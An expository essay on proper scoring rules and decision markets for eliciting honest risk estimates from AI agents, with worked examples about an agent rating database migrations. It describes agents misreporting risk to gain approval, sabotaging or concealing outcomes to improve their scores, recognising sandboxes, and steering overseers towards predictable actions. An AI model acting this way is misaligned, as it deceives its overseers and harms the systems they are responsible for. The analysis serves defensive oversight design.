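The impossibility proof assumes that the overseer never runs a blocked action. Chen, Kash and colleagues drop this assumption in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* and give every action some known chance of going ahead. When an action that had probability d of running does run, they divide its score by d. Because the action is scored only with probability d, the two factors cancel, and the reporter's expected score is the same as if the overseer observed and scored every outcome.

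Suppose the engineer runs one blocked migration in 1,000, chosen by a random draw, and a Brier unit is worth $100. Scores for these migrations are then multiplied by 1,000. For an honest report of 2%, the possibilities are:

| What happens to the blocked migration | Chance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It stays blocked | 99.9% | $0 |
| It runs and the data survives | 0.098% | $40 |
| It runs and the data is lost | 0.002% | $96,040 |

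The expected penalty is $1.96, the same as if the engineer could see every outcome. The expected harm is one data loss for every 50,000 blocked requests at this level of risk, or one for every 5,000 if the risk is 20%. An overseer could accept that for a recoverable database, but running even one blocked request in 1,000 may be too many if the harm must never happen.

The method restores the ordinary incentive but doesn't strengthen it, so reporting 0.9% instead of 2% still costs 1.2 cents on average. For the Brier score alone to outweigh a $50 gain from approval, the engineer would have to make a Brier unit worth $500,000, and the penalty in the last row would be about $480 million. The engineer therefore still needs something like Boutilier's charge to offset the private gain.

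Chen and colleagues prove that these features are unavoidable. Every action needs some chance of running, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. They also show that the smallest chance a budget allows is the largest unweighted payment divided by the budget. With unweighted payments of up to $100 and a budget of $100,000, the smallest chance is one in 1,000.

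Choosing actions at random without the right weights can do harm when several experts take turns revising a shared forecast and each earns the resulting improvement in its score. Chen and Kash describe a random decision rule and a score that work together for a single expert. In a market that uses both, a trader who agrees with the current forecasts of 80% and 70% does best by changing both to 75%, which destroys the information in them.

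Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents with private information who repeatedly chose between actions when only the chosen action's result was visible. The agents could learn to solve the task when they were scored with rules that are strictly proper for such decisions. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves the risk of large payments to a third party, but the insurance does not reduce the harm from actions that are allowed to go ahead.

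The most serious objection is that the engineer may not run the script the draw picks. If that script has a 40% risk, the engineer has every reason to cancel it, and a reporter who expects this no longer expects to be scored. Chen and colleagues themselves write that a manager who knowingly risks hiring the slower of two developers is "simply not credible". Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that scoring very rare actions in training would require enormous amounts of data.

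### Running the blocked action in a sandbox

Unlike a hiring manager, the engineer can test what was blocked, by running the script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and scoring the report on what happens there. This avoids risking the real database or having to multiply the payments by 1,000.

Scoring reports against a sandbox run works to the extent that the sandbox reproduces the causes of the harm. If a faulty line in the script would delete records, running it on a full copy of the database should reveal the fault. The copy won't reveal a failure that occurs only when customers place orders during the migration, or when the script reaches a backup service outside the sandbox. Suppose the real risk is 2%, but only half of it comes from failures that can occur in the sandbox. The reporter then scores best by reporting 1%, because the score depends on how accurately the report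 forecasts the sandbox run. The engineer can correct for this if they know the proportion and it is stable, but a reporter who knows which failures the sandbox misses can propose scripts that fail in those ways.

The agent must also behave in the sandbox as it would in production. This is easy to ensure for a fixed script, but much harder when the agent improvises and can recognise the sandbox. Some actions, such as emailing a journalist, have no useful sandbox because the harm depends on how people respond.

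### Giving the reporter a share of the result

An overseer who won't randomise can pay the reporter according to how well the decision turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, and an overseer who always follows the recommendation. They show that every proper payment rule in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the overseer's project.

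Suppose a successful migration is worth $1 to the engineer, a data loss costs $99, and a blocked migration is worth nothing. If p is the probability of data loss, running the script has an expected value of 1 − 100p dollars, which is positive only when p is below the 1% threshold. A reporter who holds one share receives $1 after a success, pays $99 after a loss, and gets nothing after a block, so the reporter wants approval exactly when the engineer would. Unlike the bet that pays out when data is lost, the share never lets the reporter profit from a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that in mechanisms with several experts, too, none may bet against the project as long as any of them might still change the decision.

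To learn the reporter's estimate as well, the engineer can sell more shares at a rising price, say one cent for the first, two cents for the second and so on. A reporter who believes the risk is 0.5% values each share at 50 cents and buys 50 of them. One who believes it is 0.2% buys 80. But any reporter who believes the risk is above 1% buys none, and the action is blocked, so this method doesn't get around Othman and Sandholm's result either.

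A reporter who gains privately from approval needs to hold more shares. At a 2% risk, each share loses $1 on average if the script runs, so it takes more than 50 shares to outweigh a $50 gain. The reporter would owe about $5,000 if the data disappeared, far less than the $500,000 stake under the Brier score.

Shares reveal only the expected value of the recommended action. This determines the probability of harm when the only possible results are success and one kind of harm, but not when there are several kinds. A 1% chance of a $1,000 loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 loss have the same expected cost, so the reporter earns the same for reporting either. An overseer who wants to know the probability of the worst outcome can't reward accuracy about it separately, because that would give the reporter a reason to recommend predictable actions over good ones.

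The overseer must also be able to put a value on every outcome. Hudson considers this difficult in general and points out that some outcomes could change what the overseer values, or impair the overseer's ability to report it honestly.

### What can still be elicited about an approved action

Boeken and colleagues first prove a broader impossibility result: if the overseer might respond to forecasts in any way, ordinary proper scores can fail to reward honesty even for the action the overseer takes. In their proof, the overseer takes a hard-to-predict action when the forecast is nearly right and an easy-to-predict one otherwise, so a false forecast earns a better score. They then find two ways to elicit more than the expected value.

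One way to keep the report honest is to add a small proper score to the expert's share of the result. This works if the overseer knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some minimum, and the added score is never worth more than that minimum. The expert then has no incentive to recommend a worse but more predictable action, and has a strict incentive to describe the chosen action accurately, including the probability of each kind of harm.

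But the incentive to report honestly can be tiny. Suppose the engineer knows that every migration has a risk either below 0.8% or above 1.2%, so running and blocking always differ in value by more than 20 cents. The added Brier score can then be worth at most 20 cents. A reporter who believes the risk is 0.5% but reports 0.2% loses about 0.0002 cents on average.

The other way removes the reward for predictability. Steering the decision towards a predictable action pays only because it reduces the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier penalty. If the overseer takes the same action many times, the observed frequency f of harm makes it possible to estimate the cost of misreporting, (p − r)², alone. For n cases with a common forecast r, the estimate is

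(f − r)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The correction is needed because f varies by chance. On average the estimate equals (p − r)², so a reporter who wants to minimise it does best by reporting r. The formula needs at least two cases, and with so few the result is very noisy. For 200 similar migrations with four losses, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0000015 and a forecast of 2% scores −0.0000985. The difference is 0.0001, the same small penalty for lying as at the start, so this method also needs a separate remedy for a reporter who wants approval. It gives no reason to be honest about actions that never run.

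### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the reward for predictability without repeated cases, by asking two or more forecasters and paying each one their own proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first expects

(p − r₂)² − (p − r₁)².

The p(1 − p) term cancels because it affects both forecasters equally. Steering the overseer towards a predictable action improves both scores by the same amount, so it gives neither forecaster an advantage.

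Hudson proves that this payment works when the overseer is "optimistic", judging each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. In every equilibrium (a situation where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report), the overseer takes the best action and all the forecasters describe it honestly.

Hudson first proves that every forecaster expects a score of zero in equilibrium, then rules out lies that affect the decision. Suppose a migration has a 2% risk and both forecasters say 0.5%. This shared lie isn't stable, because either one can switch to 2% and expect to gain 0.015² while the migration still runs on the other's forecast. If the risk is instead 0.5% and both say 5%, either one can switch to 0.5%, which gets the migration approved, and expect to gain 0.045². Hudson also proves that, among payment rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters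 symmetrically, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives the result.

For risk estimates, an optimistic overseer believes the lowest number. That does no harm in equilibrium, but it is a strange policy for an engineer who has just received forecasts of 0.5% and 5%, and Hudson concedes that overseers may find it difficult to commit to. With two forecasters, averaging their reports also works, but the proof requires that each can change the decision alone by overstating the merits of one action and understating those of the alternatives. A fixed 1% threshold removes that power. If one forecaster reports 5% for a safe migration, the other can lower the average only to 2.5%, even by reporting 0%, so the migration stays blocked, though this errs on the side of caution.

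Under the theorem, a forecaster loses nothing by reporting honestly on untaken actions, but a dishonest report might score just as well. Another of Hudson's rules makes honesty strictly best for every action by having the overseer take an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise the best action. But slight noise in the forecasts is enough to make this overseer choose at random. A safer variant randomises only among actions that the overseer would be willing to take knowing the true risks, so it never requires running the worst scripts.

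Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated overseer mostly chose the actions that the forecasts favoured. The training deliberately let the forecasting models learn from how their predictions affected the choice. Models trained on their own scores alone became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they learned to steer the overseer towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum training, accuracy kept rising both for the chosen action and across all eight, and the overseer's results kept improving.

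In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two differing predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that stopped rewarding it. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or used more than two predictions, but they all come from the same toy setting.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Two copies of one model may nearly meet this condition, and the simulation still worked when predictions differed somewhat, but an operator and an outside auditor usually know different things. The theorem also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. If both are coding agents trained with rewards for finishing tasks, they may both want the migration to run, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel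 that interest. When one honestly says 2%, the other can say just under 1% and get an optimistic engineer to approve the script. The second agent expects to lose only 0.0001 of a Brier unit by doing this, so a unit must again be worth 10,000 times as much to it as approval to deter the false report.

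## What if the reporter can influence whether the harm happens?

The coding agent runs the script it is rating, so it can make data loss less likely by taking a backup, or certain by deleting the records itself. An ordinary scoring rule can reward either. Under the Brier score, an honest reporter with belief p expects a score of

−p(1 − p).

This is zero, the best possible score, when the harm is certain or impossible, and lowest, at −0.25, when the probability of harm is 50%. A reporter at 50% therefore gains 0.25 by either preventing the harm or causing it.

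When the risk is 2%, an agent gains from a small change in the risk only if the change lowers it. If one unit of Brier score is worth $100, an agent that halves the risk to 1% gains 97 cents on average. But an agent that reports 100% and then wipes the database gains $1.96 on average, and wiping a database is usually easier than making a migration safer.

The engineer's 1% threshold gives some protection, because a script rated at 100% never runs, and an agent that reported less than 1% scores badly if the data disappears. The incentive matters more when the activity goes ahead regardless of the report. Suppose a regulator asks an operator for the probability that its agents will lose any customer data this quarter, and the agents run 100 independent migrations with a 2% risk each. The honest answer is 87%. If the operator sabotages one migration, data loss becomes certain and its expected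 score rises by $11.50. If it instead repairs a fault and halves the risk of every migration, the probability of data loss falls to 63%. The outcome is then harder to predict, so the operator's expected score drops by $11.70.

Sabotage may cost more than such sums. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who bet on whether their own project will succeed. If working hard and loafing differ in cost by an amount within a certain range, the bets don't change how hard they work, and they report truthfully. If the costs are equal, the bets can distort both their effort and their reports. Similarly, an operator that would owe $150 in refunds and repairs after a data loss has no reason to cause one for $11.50. But deterring a lie about a single migration could take a Brier stake of $500,000, as calculated earlier, and at that stake the operator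 would earn about $57,500 from sabotage.

### Rules that never pay for harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never rewards a reporter for making things worse for the overseer, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

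For a yes-or-no harm, the rule's convex curve, which plots the expected score for honest reporting against the probability of harm, must never rise as that probability rises. The curve's slope at any report equals the score if the harm occurs minus the score if it doesn't, so if the curve never rises, no report gives the reporter a reason to hope for harm. The Brier curve, p² − p, fails this test because it rises when p is above 50%.

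The simplest remedy is to add a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever no harm occurs. A report of r then earns −(1 − r)² after harm and 1 − r² otherwise. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so misreporting still costs (p − r)² and the rule remains strictly proper. The honest expected score becomes

−p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = (1 − p)²,

which falls steadily from 1 when harm is impossible to 0 when it is certain. With any smaller bonus, a reporter who had said 100% would still prefer the harm to happen. For the operator with 100 migrations, halving the risk now raises the expected score by $11.64.

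This bonus conflicts with the earlier remedy for risk-averse reporters, which added 0.98 whenever harm *did* occur so that their reports would move towards 1% instead of 50%. Under the no-harm bonus, the report that earns the same whether or not harm occurs is 100%, so risk-averse reporters overstate the risk. The earlier remedy is worse when the agent can delete data, because the agent would earn $98 more by reporting 100% and wiping the database than by honestly reporting 2%. Paying by lottery avoids the conflict in theory.

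The condition is stricter when there are several kinds of harm. If the reporter could bring about any mixture of outcomes, the expected score for an honest report would have to depend only on the mixture's value to the overseer. Otherwise, one of two equally valuable mixtures would have a higher expected score, and the reporter would gain by switching from the other to a mixture slightly worse for the overseer. A rule that meets this condition therefore can't be strictly proper, and like Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares, it reveals only an expected value.

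Preventing sabotage also becomes expensive when there are many reporters. An overseer can normally collect information cheaply by letting reporters take turns revising a shared forecast and paying each for the improvement in its score. Each reporter's starting score is the previous one's final score, so the total never exceeds one unit, or $100, however many take part. But someone who raises the forecast from 2% to 100% and then destroys the data earns $96. (Payments that subtract a rival's score, as Hudson proposes, have the same weakness if the rival doesn't know about the sabotage.)

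The overseer has to pay each reporter a separate no-harm bonus, because a bonus added to the shared score would appear in both the old and new scores and cancel out. Covering the largest possible revision takes two units per reporter, or $2,000 for ten reporters. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism with n reporters costs the overseer on the order of n times as much as one without the safeguard.

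The overseer could save money by asking only people who can't affect the outcome, but those people often know less. In *Trading on a Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das (2016) study markets where the people who decide an outcome may also bet on it. Prices reflect what the participants know when some of these people are unlikely to bet, but when all of them are likely to, they effectively coordinate on untruthful bets and the prices contain no useful information.

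### Repairs, cover-ups and lockouts

The payment depends on the recorded outcome, which may be easier to change than the real one. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) describes threats against journalists and altered battlefield maps, all meant to affect the outcome of bets. After a report of 2%, the agent earns $96 more under the plain Brier score if the data survives than if it disappears. The no-harm bonus raises the difference to $196, so the agent gains about twice as much by hiding a loss.

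The bonus also rewards any method of preventing the harm. The agent might repair the script, which is what the engineer wants, or it might lock the database so that customers can't place orders. Both protect the existing records. If the agent also has to forecast tonight's orders, the lockout lets it predict zero and be exactly right. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises a more extreme worry, that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or controlled by a misaligned AI. A bonus for avoiding one harm doesn't protect against others, so the overseer has to penalize the lockout too.

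Asking an agent to predict its own conduct has a similar limitation. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) show in *Predicting Own Action* that strictly proper scoring rules can lead an agent to declare how likely it is to take an action and then act accordingly. This makes the agent predictable but not necessarily careful, because an agent that says it will certainly skip a backup gets a perfect score by skipping it.

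### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

An estimate can also change the outcome even if the reporter does nothing else. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction (2022)* gives the example of an inflation forecast that pushes prices up by leading people to shop before prices rise. Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the reporter publishes r. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point, f(r) = r, meaning that the reporter still believes the number once it is public.

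In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be honest, although the bank would much prefer the first.

If the public's response changes smoothly with the report, there is always at least one fixed point, a report that is still accurate after the public responds to it. If the response changes suddenly, there may be no fixed point. For example, the engineer's threshold made every unconditional forecast of data loss wrong. Adding "if the script runs" to the question solved that problem, but a conditional question about the bank would have to specify how thousands of depositors behave.

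In the bank example, the Brier score gives the AI no reason to prefer a low chance of a run to a high one. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of −0.09, while 60% has −0.24. The AI scores better than any of these by dishonestly reporting 100%, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected score of −0.054. The no-harm bonus leads the AI to favour the safer outcome, but its best report is then about 2%, which results in an 8% chance of a run, four times the reported risk.

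Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which a false report earns a better score. The proof starts with a world where every report makes itself true, and chooses one report to be the fixed point. Because the rule's curve is strictly convex, some other report scores better than the chosen one. The proof then weakens the influence of reports very slightly, so that only the chosen report still comes exactly true. The scores barely change, so the other report still scores better, although it is now false. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report between 0 and 100% is almost never a fixed point.

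*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* illustrates the incentive with a trader who holds many securities that pay out if an event occurs. If buying one more makes the event more likely, the trader may buy it at a loss, because the purchase raises the value of all the others.

The size of the lie depends on the reporter's influence and on the rule's curve, G. At the best report, provided it lies between 0 and 100%,

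r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The last fraction is at most 0.5 in size for the Brier score, or about 0.22 for the log score. Suppose an operator publishes its estimate of the chance of an outage, and worried customers export their data, which strains the system. If the chance of an outage is 22.5% plus a quarter of the published figure, the only honest report is 30%. Under the Brier score, the report with the best expected score is 20%, which makes the true chance 27.5%, an error of 7.5 percentage points. For this degree of influence, the largest possible error is 12.5 points under the Brier score and about 5.5 under the log score.

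Forecasts over more outcomes have the same problem. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best Brier report and the true probabilities was 0.10. (The measure is the square root of the summed squared errors.)

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that exponential curves can make the error arbitrarily small. A falling curve such as G(p) = e^(−Kp) also never rewards the reporter for making harm more likely. In the outage example, K = 50 keeps the error within half a percentage point, but the reporter's incentive to be accurate is then about two million times weaker around 30% than around 1%. Even at 10% it is about 90 times weaker, though an engineer who cares only about risks near 1% might accept that. They also prove that any rule with such small errors must have similarly uneven incentives,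 and that with three outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model that also includes audits.

### Training a forecaster without rewarding its influence

The overseer of an AI forecaster can also keep an ordinary proper scoring rule and change how training uses it. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, the forecaster issues a report, and training then adjusts the next report to fit the resulting probabilities as if the new report could not change them. In the outage example, a forecaster that begins at 0% moves to 22.5%, then 28.1%, then 29.5%, and approaches 30%. Training doesn't reward it for changing the outcome, so it settles only at a fixed point, where its report matches the probability that results from it. Suitable forms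 of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, also lead to fixed points. Prediction markets come close to them if each trader has little influence.

These methods don't choose the best fixed point. In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. A forecaster that happened to start at 65% would become accurate by making a bank run very likely.

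The method from Boeken and colleagues that scores reporters only on their misreporting, estimated from repeated cases, also works here. Every accurate report then has the same expected score, so a reporter who estimates a 50% risk gains nothing by causing or preventing the harm. If the overseer adds a payment for safety, a reporter whose forecasts affect the outcome again has a reason to lie. With a one-unit bonus for avoiding an outage, the operator's best report would be about 8%, though the true chance would be 24%.

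Another approach, which Oesterheld and colleagues trace to Armstrong and O'Rorke, is to ask for predictions about situations that the forecast can't influence. For example, the overseer could seal a random selection of estimates and score only those. This removes the incentive to influence people through the forecast, but an agent that runs the script can still delete the data while its estimate is sealed.

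## Can estimates of very rare harms be scored at all?

The harms that worry overseers most are far less likely than a data loss with a 2% chance of happening, and their rarity causes two separate problems. The penalty for a false estimate is smaller, and it takes longer to collect a record that shows the estimate was false. Choosing a better scoring rule helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

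### What a false estimate costs

A reporter who believes the risk is 2% but reports 0.5% loses 0.015² = 0.000225 of a unit in expectation under the Brier score, and about 0.013 under the log score. The ratio between these losses grows as the risk falls, because the expected loss from understating a risk tenfold shrinks with the square of the risk under the Brier score but only in proportion to the risk under the log score. The last two columns give the value a unit must have for the expected loss to equal a $50 gain from approval.

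| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Log cost | Brier unit needed | Log unit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.000225 | 0.013 | $222,000 | $3,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | $62 million | $36,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000014 | $62 trillion | $36 million |

This decline occurs under every proper scoring rule. The honest, higher report can pay more than the understated one only when the harm occurs, or else everyone would choose it. If the payments for the two reports never differ by more than B dollars, understating a risk of p therefore lowers the expected payment by at most p × B. To offset a $50 gain from understating a one-in-a-million risk, B has to be at least $50 million.

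Boutilier proposes a charge that cancels the reporter's private gain, which makes such stakes unnecessary. But the reporter may have to work to find out whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the score pays $100 per unit and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, reporting it correctly instead of as 1 in 10,000 earns, on average, less than a hundredth of a cent more under the Brier score and 14 cents more under the log score.

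Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The first gets the better Brier score on average, because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, since the first forecaster has ruled out something that happens one time in ten. Similarly, for a 1-in-1,000 event, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson recommends the log score instead.

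*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that the Brier score is still strictly proper. Both of Jewson's forecasters would do better by saying 10%, so the example doesn't show that the score rewards dishonesty.

Jewson's objection does matter to an overseer who must choose between two imperfect reporters. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows that scores of this kind average the regret of users who act at different thresholds. The Brier score counts all thresholds equally. If a script's true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% misleads users with thresholds below 10%, while a forecast of 25% misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%. The second band is wider, so the 25% forecast gets the worse Brier score. But the engineer with the 1% threshold would approve the script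 on the 0% forecast and block it on the 25% forecast. That engineer should use the log score, or another rule whose curve bends most at low probabilities.

### Limiting the log penalty

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it makes experts think carefully before reporting a very low probability. The drawback is that an expert who reports zero incurs an infinite penalty if the harm occurs, which nobody can pay.

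*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that capping the penalty, the obvious fix, makes the rule improper. Suppose that when harm occurs, the score treats any reported probability below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000. A reporter who believes the risk is 1 in 2,000 then gets the same score after harm whether they report 1 in 2,000 or zero, and a slightly better score without harm if they report zero. Reporting zero also gives the best expected score to anyone who believes the risk is above 1 in 1,000 but below about 0.27%.

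Limiting the range of reports is safer than limiting the scores. If the overseer accepts only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, the penalty can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. Reporters whose beliefs lie in that range still do best by stating them. Those who believe the risk is lower do best by reporting exactly 0.1%, so the overseer doesn't learn how far below 0.1% they think it is.

### How many actions expose a false estimate

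Suppose an operator claims that its agents lose data in 1 migration in 10,000, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the record is under the true rate than under the claimed one. Each loss multiplies it by 10, and each harmless migration multiplies it by about 0.9991. On average its logarithm grows by 0.0014 per migration, which is also the log-score cost of the lie, because the difference between two reporters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To reach a ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, takes

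ln 20 / 0.0014 ≈ 2,100 scored actions.

If both rates are a thousand times lower, it takes about 2.1 million.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot when harms are this rare. In 2,100 migrations the overseer should expect about two losses, but there is a 12% chance of none, and the record would then favour the false claim by 6.6 to 1. For a 95% chance of reaching a ratio of 20, the overseer needs about 9,200 migrations. Clearing an honest operator also takes longer than exposing a dishonest one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 4,500 migrations on average to reach a ratio of 20 in favour of that rate over 1 in 1,000.

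A more sophisticated score won't shorten the wait for enough data to tell forecasts apart. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites a theorem by Neyman and Pearson, which says that no test between two fully specified hypotheses is more powerful than one that uses the likelihood ratio. In the paper's simulations, the plain log score was much better at telling two forecasts apart in the far tail than scores weighted towards extreme outcomes.

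### Judging estimates only after disasters

With so many uneventful actions to score, an overseer may be tempted to examine estimates only when something goes wrong, as courts and newspapers often do. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. A higher court later cleared the scientists.

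Judging forecasts only after catastrophes rewards forecasters who predict catastrophe every time, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who knew the mean of each outcome's distribution with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all the outcomes, the informed forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

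For a yes-or-no harm the distortion has a simple formula. If the overseer multiplies a proper score by w whenever harm occurs, a reporter with belief p does best by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If an engineer scoring risk estimates counts data losses 50 times as heavily as successes, someone who believes the risk is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting 50.5%. If the engineer scores only the losses, they should expect everyone to report 100%. An operator who wants approval has a reason to report a lower risk, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel.

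*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast, as a calibration check does, instead of by outcome. Judging estimates only on the migrations that lost data is misleading, because even perfect estimates for those migrations would mostly have been low.

Choosing cases by forecast can also go wrong if the reporter controls which cases qualify. Taggart imagines an agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems only when the first predicts at least 20 mm. The first system's developers can avoid every comparison by keeping its forecasts just below that. Similarly, if an engineer audits only migrations that an agent rates above 0.5%, the agent could avoid every audit by keeping its ratings just below that threshold.

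When harm comes in degrees, an overseer can emphasise severe outcomes and still use a proper score. The overseer asks for the probability that the loss will exceed each of many thresholds, gives each answer a Brier score, and weights the scores for high thresholds more heavily. Because the weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting honestly. With such weights, the well-informed forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues again beat the extremist, with a penalty of 0.018 against 0.575. But a third forecaster, who ignored all current information and always gave the long-run distribution, scored 0.019, so the weighted score barely rewarded being well informed.

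### Losses with no upper limit

A migration might lose ten records or ten million, so an overseer may want a whole distribution of possible losses. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scores can't reliably show whether the tail of such a distribution, which covers the largest losses, is right. Suppose a reporter alters the true distribution by adding a one-in-a-billion chance that the loss is drawn from a distribution with a much heavier tail. The altered distribution overstates the chance of very large losses by a factor that grows without limit as the losses get larger. Yet its expected score is almost the same as the true distribution's, and the reporter can make the difference as small as they like by reducing the one-in-a-billion chance further.

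Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, note that one common family of scores penalizes omitting a real chance of an enormous loss as little as including a false one. They also show that using many scores together doesn't solve the problem. If a set of proper scores penalized every overly heavy tail by at least some minimum amount, its largest penalty for an overly light tail would have to be unlimited. The set could then distinguish a correct forecast from an incorrect one but couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts.

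These results don't apply to a single yes-or-no harm, such as the loss of more than a million records. A strictly proper score still favours the true probability of such a harm, however slightly, so the overseer can ask for the probability that losses will exceed each of a few stated sizes. Allen and colleagues suggest checking separately how often losses exceed a high threshold and how large they are when they do. Both checks need some losses above the threshold.

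### Pooling records and scoring near misses

An operator that runs 100 migrations a quarter needs more than five years to collect records of 2,100 migrations, and over 5,000 years to collect 2.1 million. A thousand such operators pooling their records would reach 2.1 million in about five years.

That calculation assumes independent failures, but copies of one model share its faults. Suppose the migrations come in groups of 1,000, each run by a single model version, with a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same group. The overseer then needs about 11 times as many migrations for the same precision, by the usual formula for clustered samples (1 + 999 × 0.01). Developers may also replace the model before the record is long enough. Pooling doesn't improve incentives either, because an operator that lies about 1,000 migrations faces 1,000 times the penalty but gets 1,000 times as many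 approvals.

Scoring intermediate steps helps with both problems. Suppose a loss happens only if the script points at the live database and the backup fails, each of which happens 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the risk of a loss is 1 in 10,000. An overseer who scores the first step needs about 210 migrations on average to expose an operator that understates that step's risk tenfold. Exposing a tenfold understatement of the risk of a loss takes about 21,000. The log-score penalty for the understatement is also about a hundred times larger for the intermediate step.

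Multiplying the probabilities is unreliable because it assumes the failures are independent. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database and the backups together. If pointing at the live database also destroys the backup half the time, the true risk is 1 in 200, fifty times the estimate from multiplication. The overseer can discover this dependence only from the rare migrations in which the first step fails, or by staging such failures in a sandbox. An operator that keeps its own log of near misses can also leave some out.

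An intermediate outcome can help score estimates of a final harm only if those estimates imply different predictions for it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, estimated threats to humanity. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report that the groups often agreed about short-run indicators but disagreed strongly about the related existential risks. When the groups agree about an indicator, its outcome can't show which group is right about the risk.

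### Test questions with known answers

Another approach is to test the reporter instead of the estimate. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst measures how well each expert's stated uncertainty fits those answers and how informative the expert's estimates are, then multiplies the two scores. Experts whose stated uncertainty fits the answers too poorly get no weight in the combined estimate.

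Studies using the model have shown that experts don't always give good probabilities. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts did so badly on the test questions that a conventional significance test would reject their stated uncertainty. But at least one expert passed in 25 of the studies. Weighting experts' estimates by performance beat two simpler ways of averaging them in 26 of the 33 studies, although the analysts used the same test questions to set the weights and to measure success. The questions have to come from the experts' own field, since an early study found that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their scores in their speciality.

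They may also have to involve similarly small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about outcomes that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and nobody knows how rare an event must be before the gains disappear.

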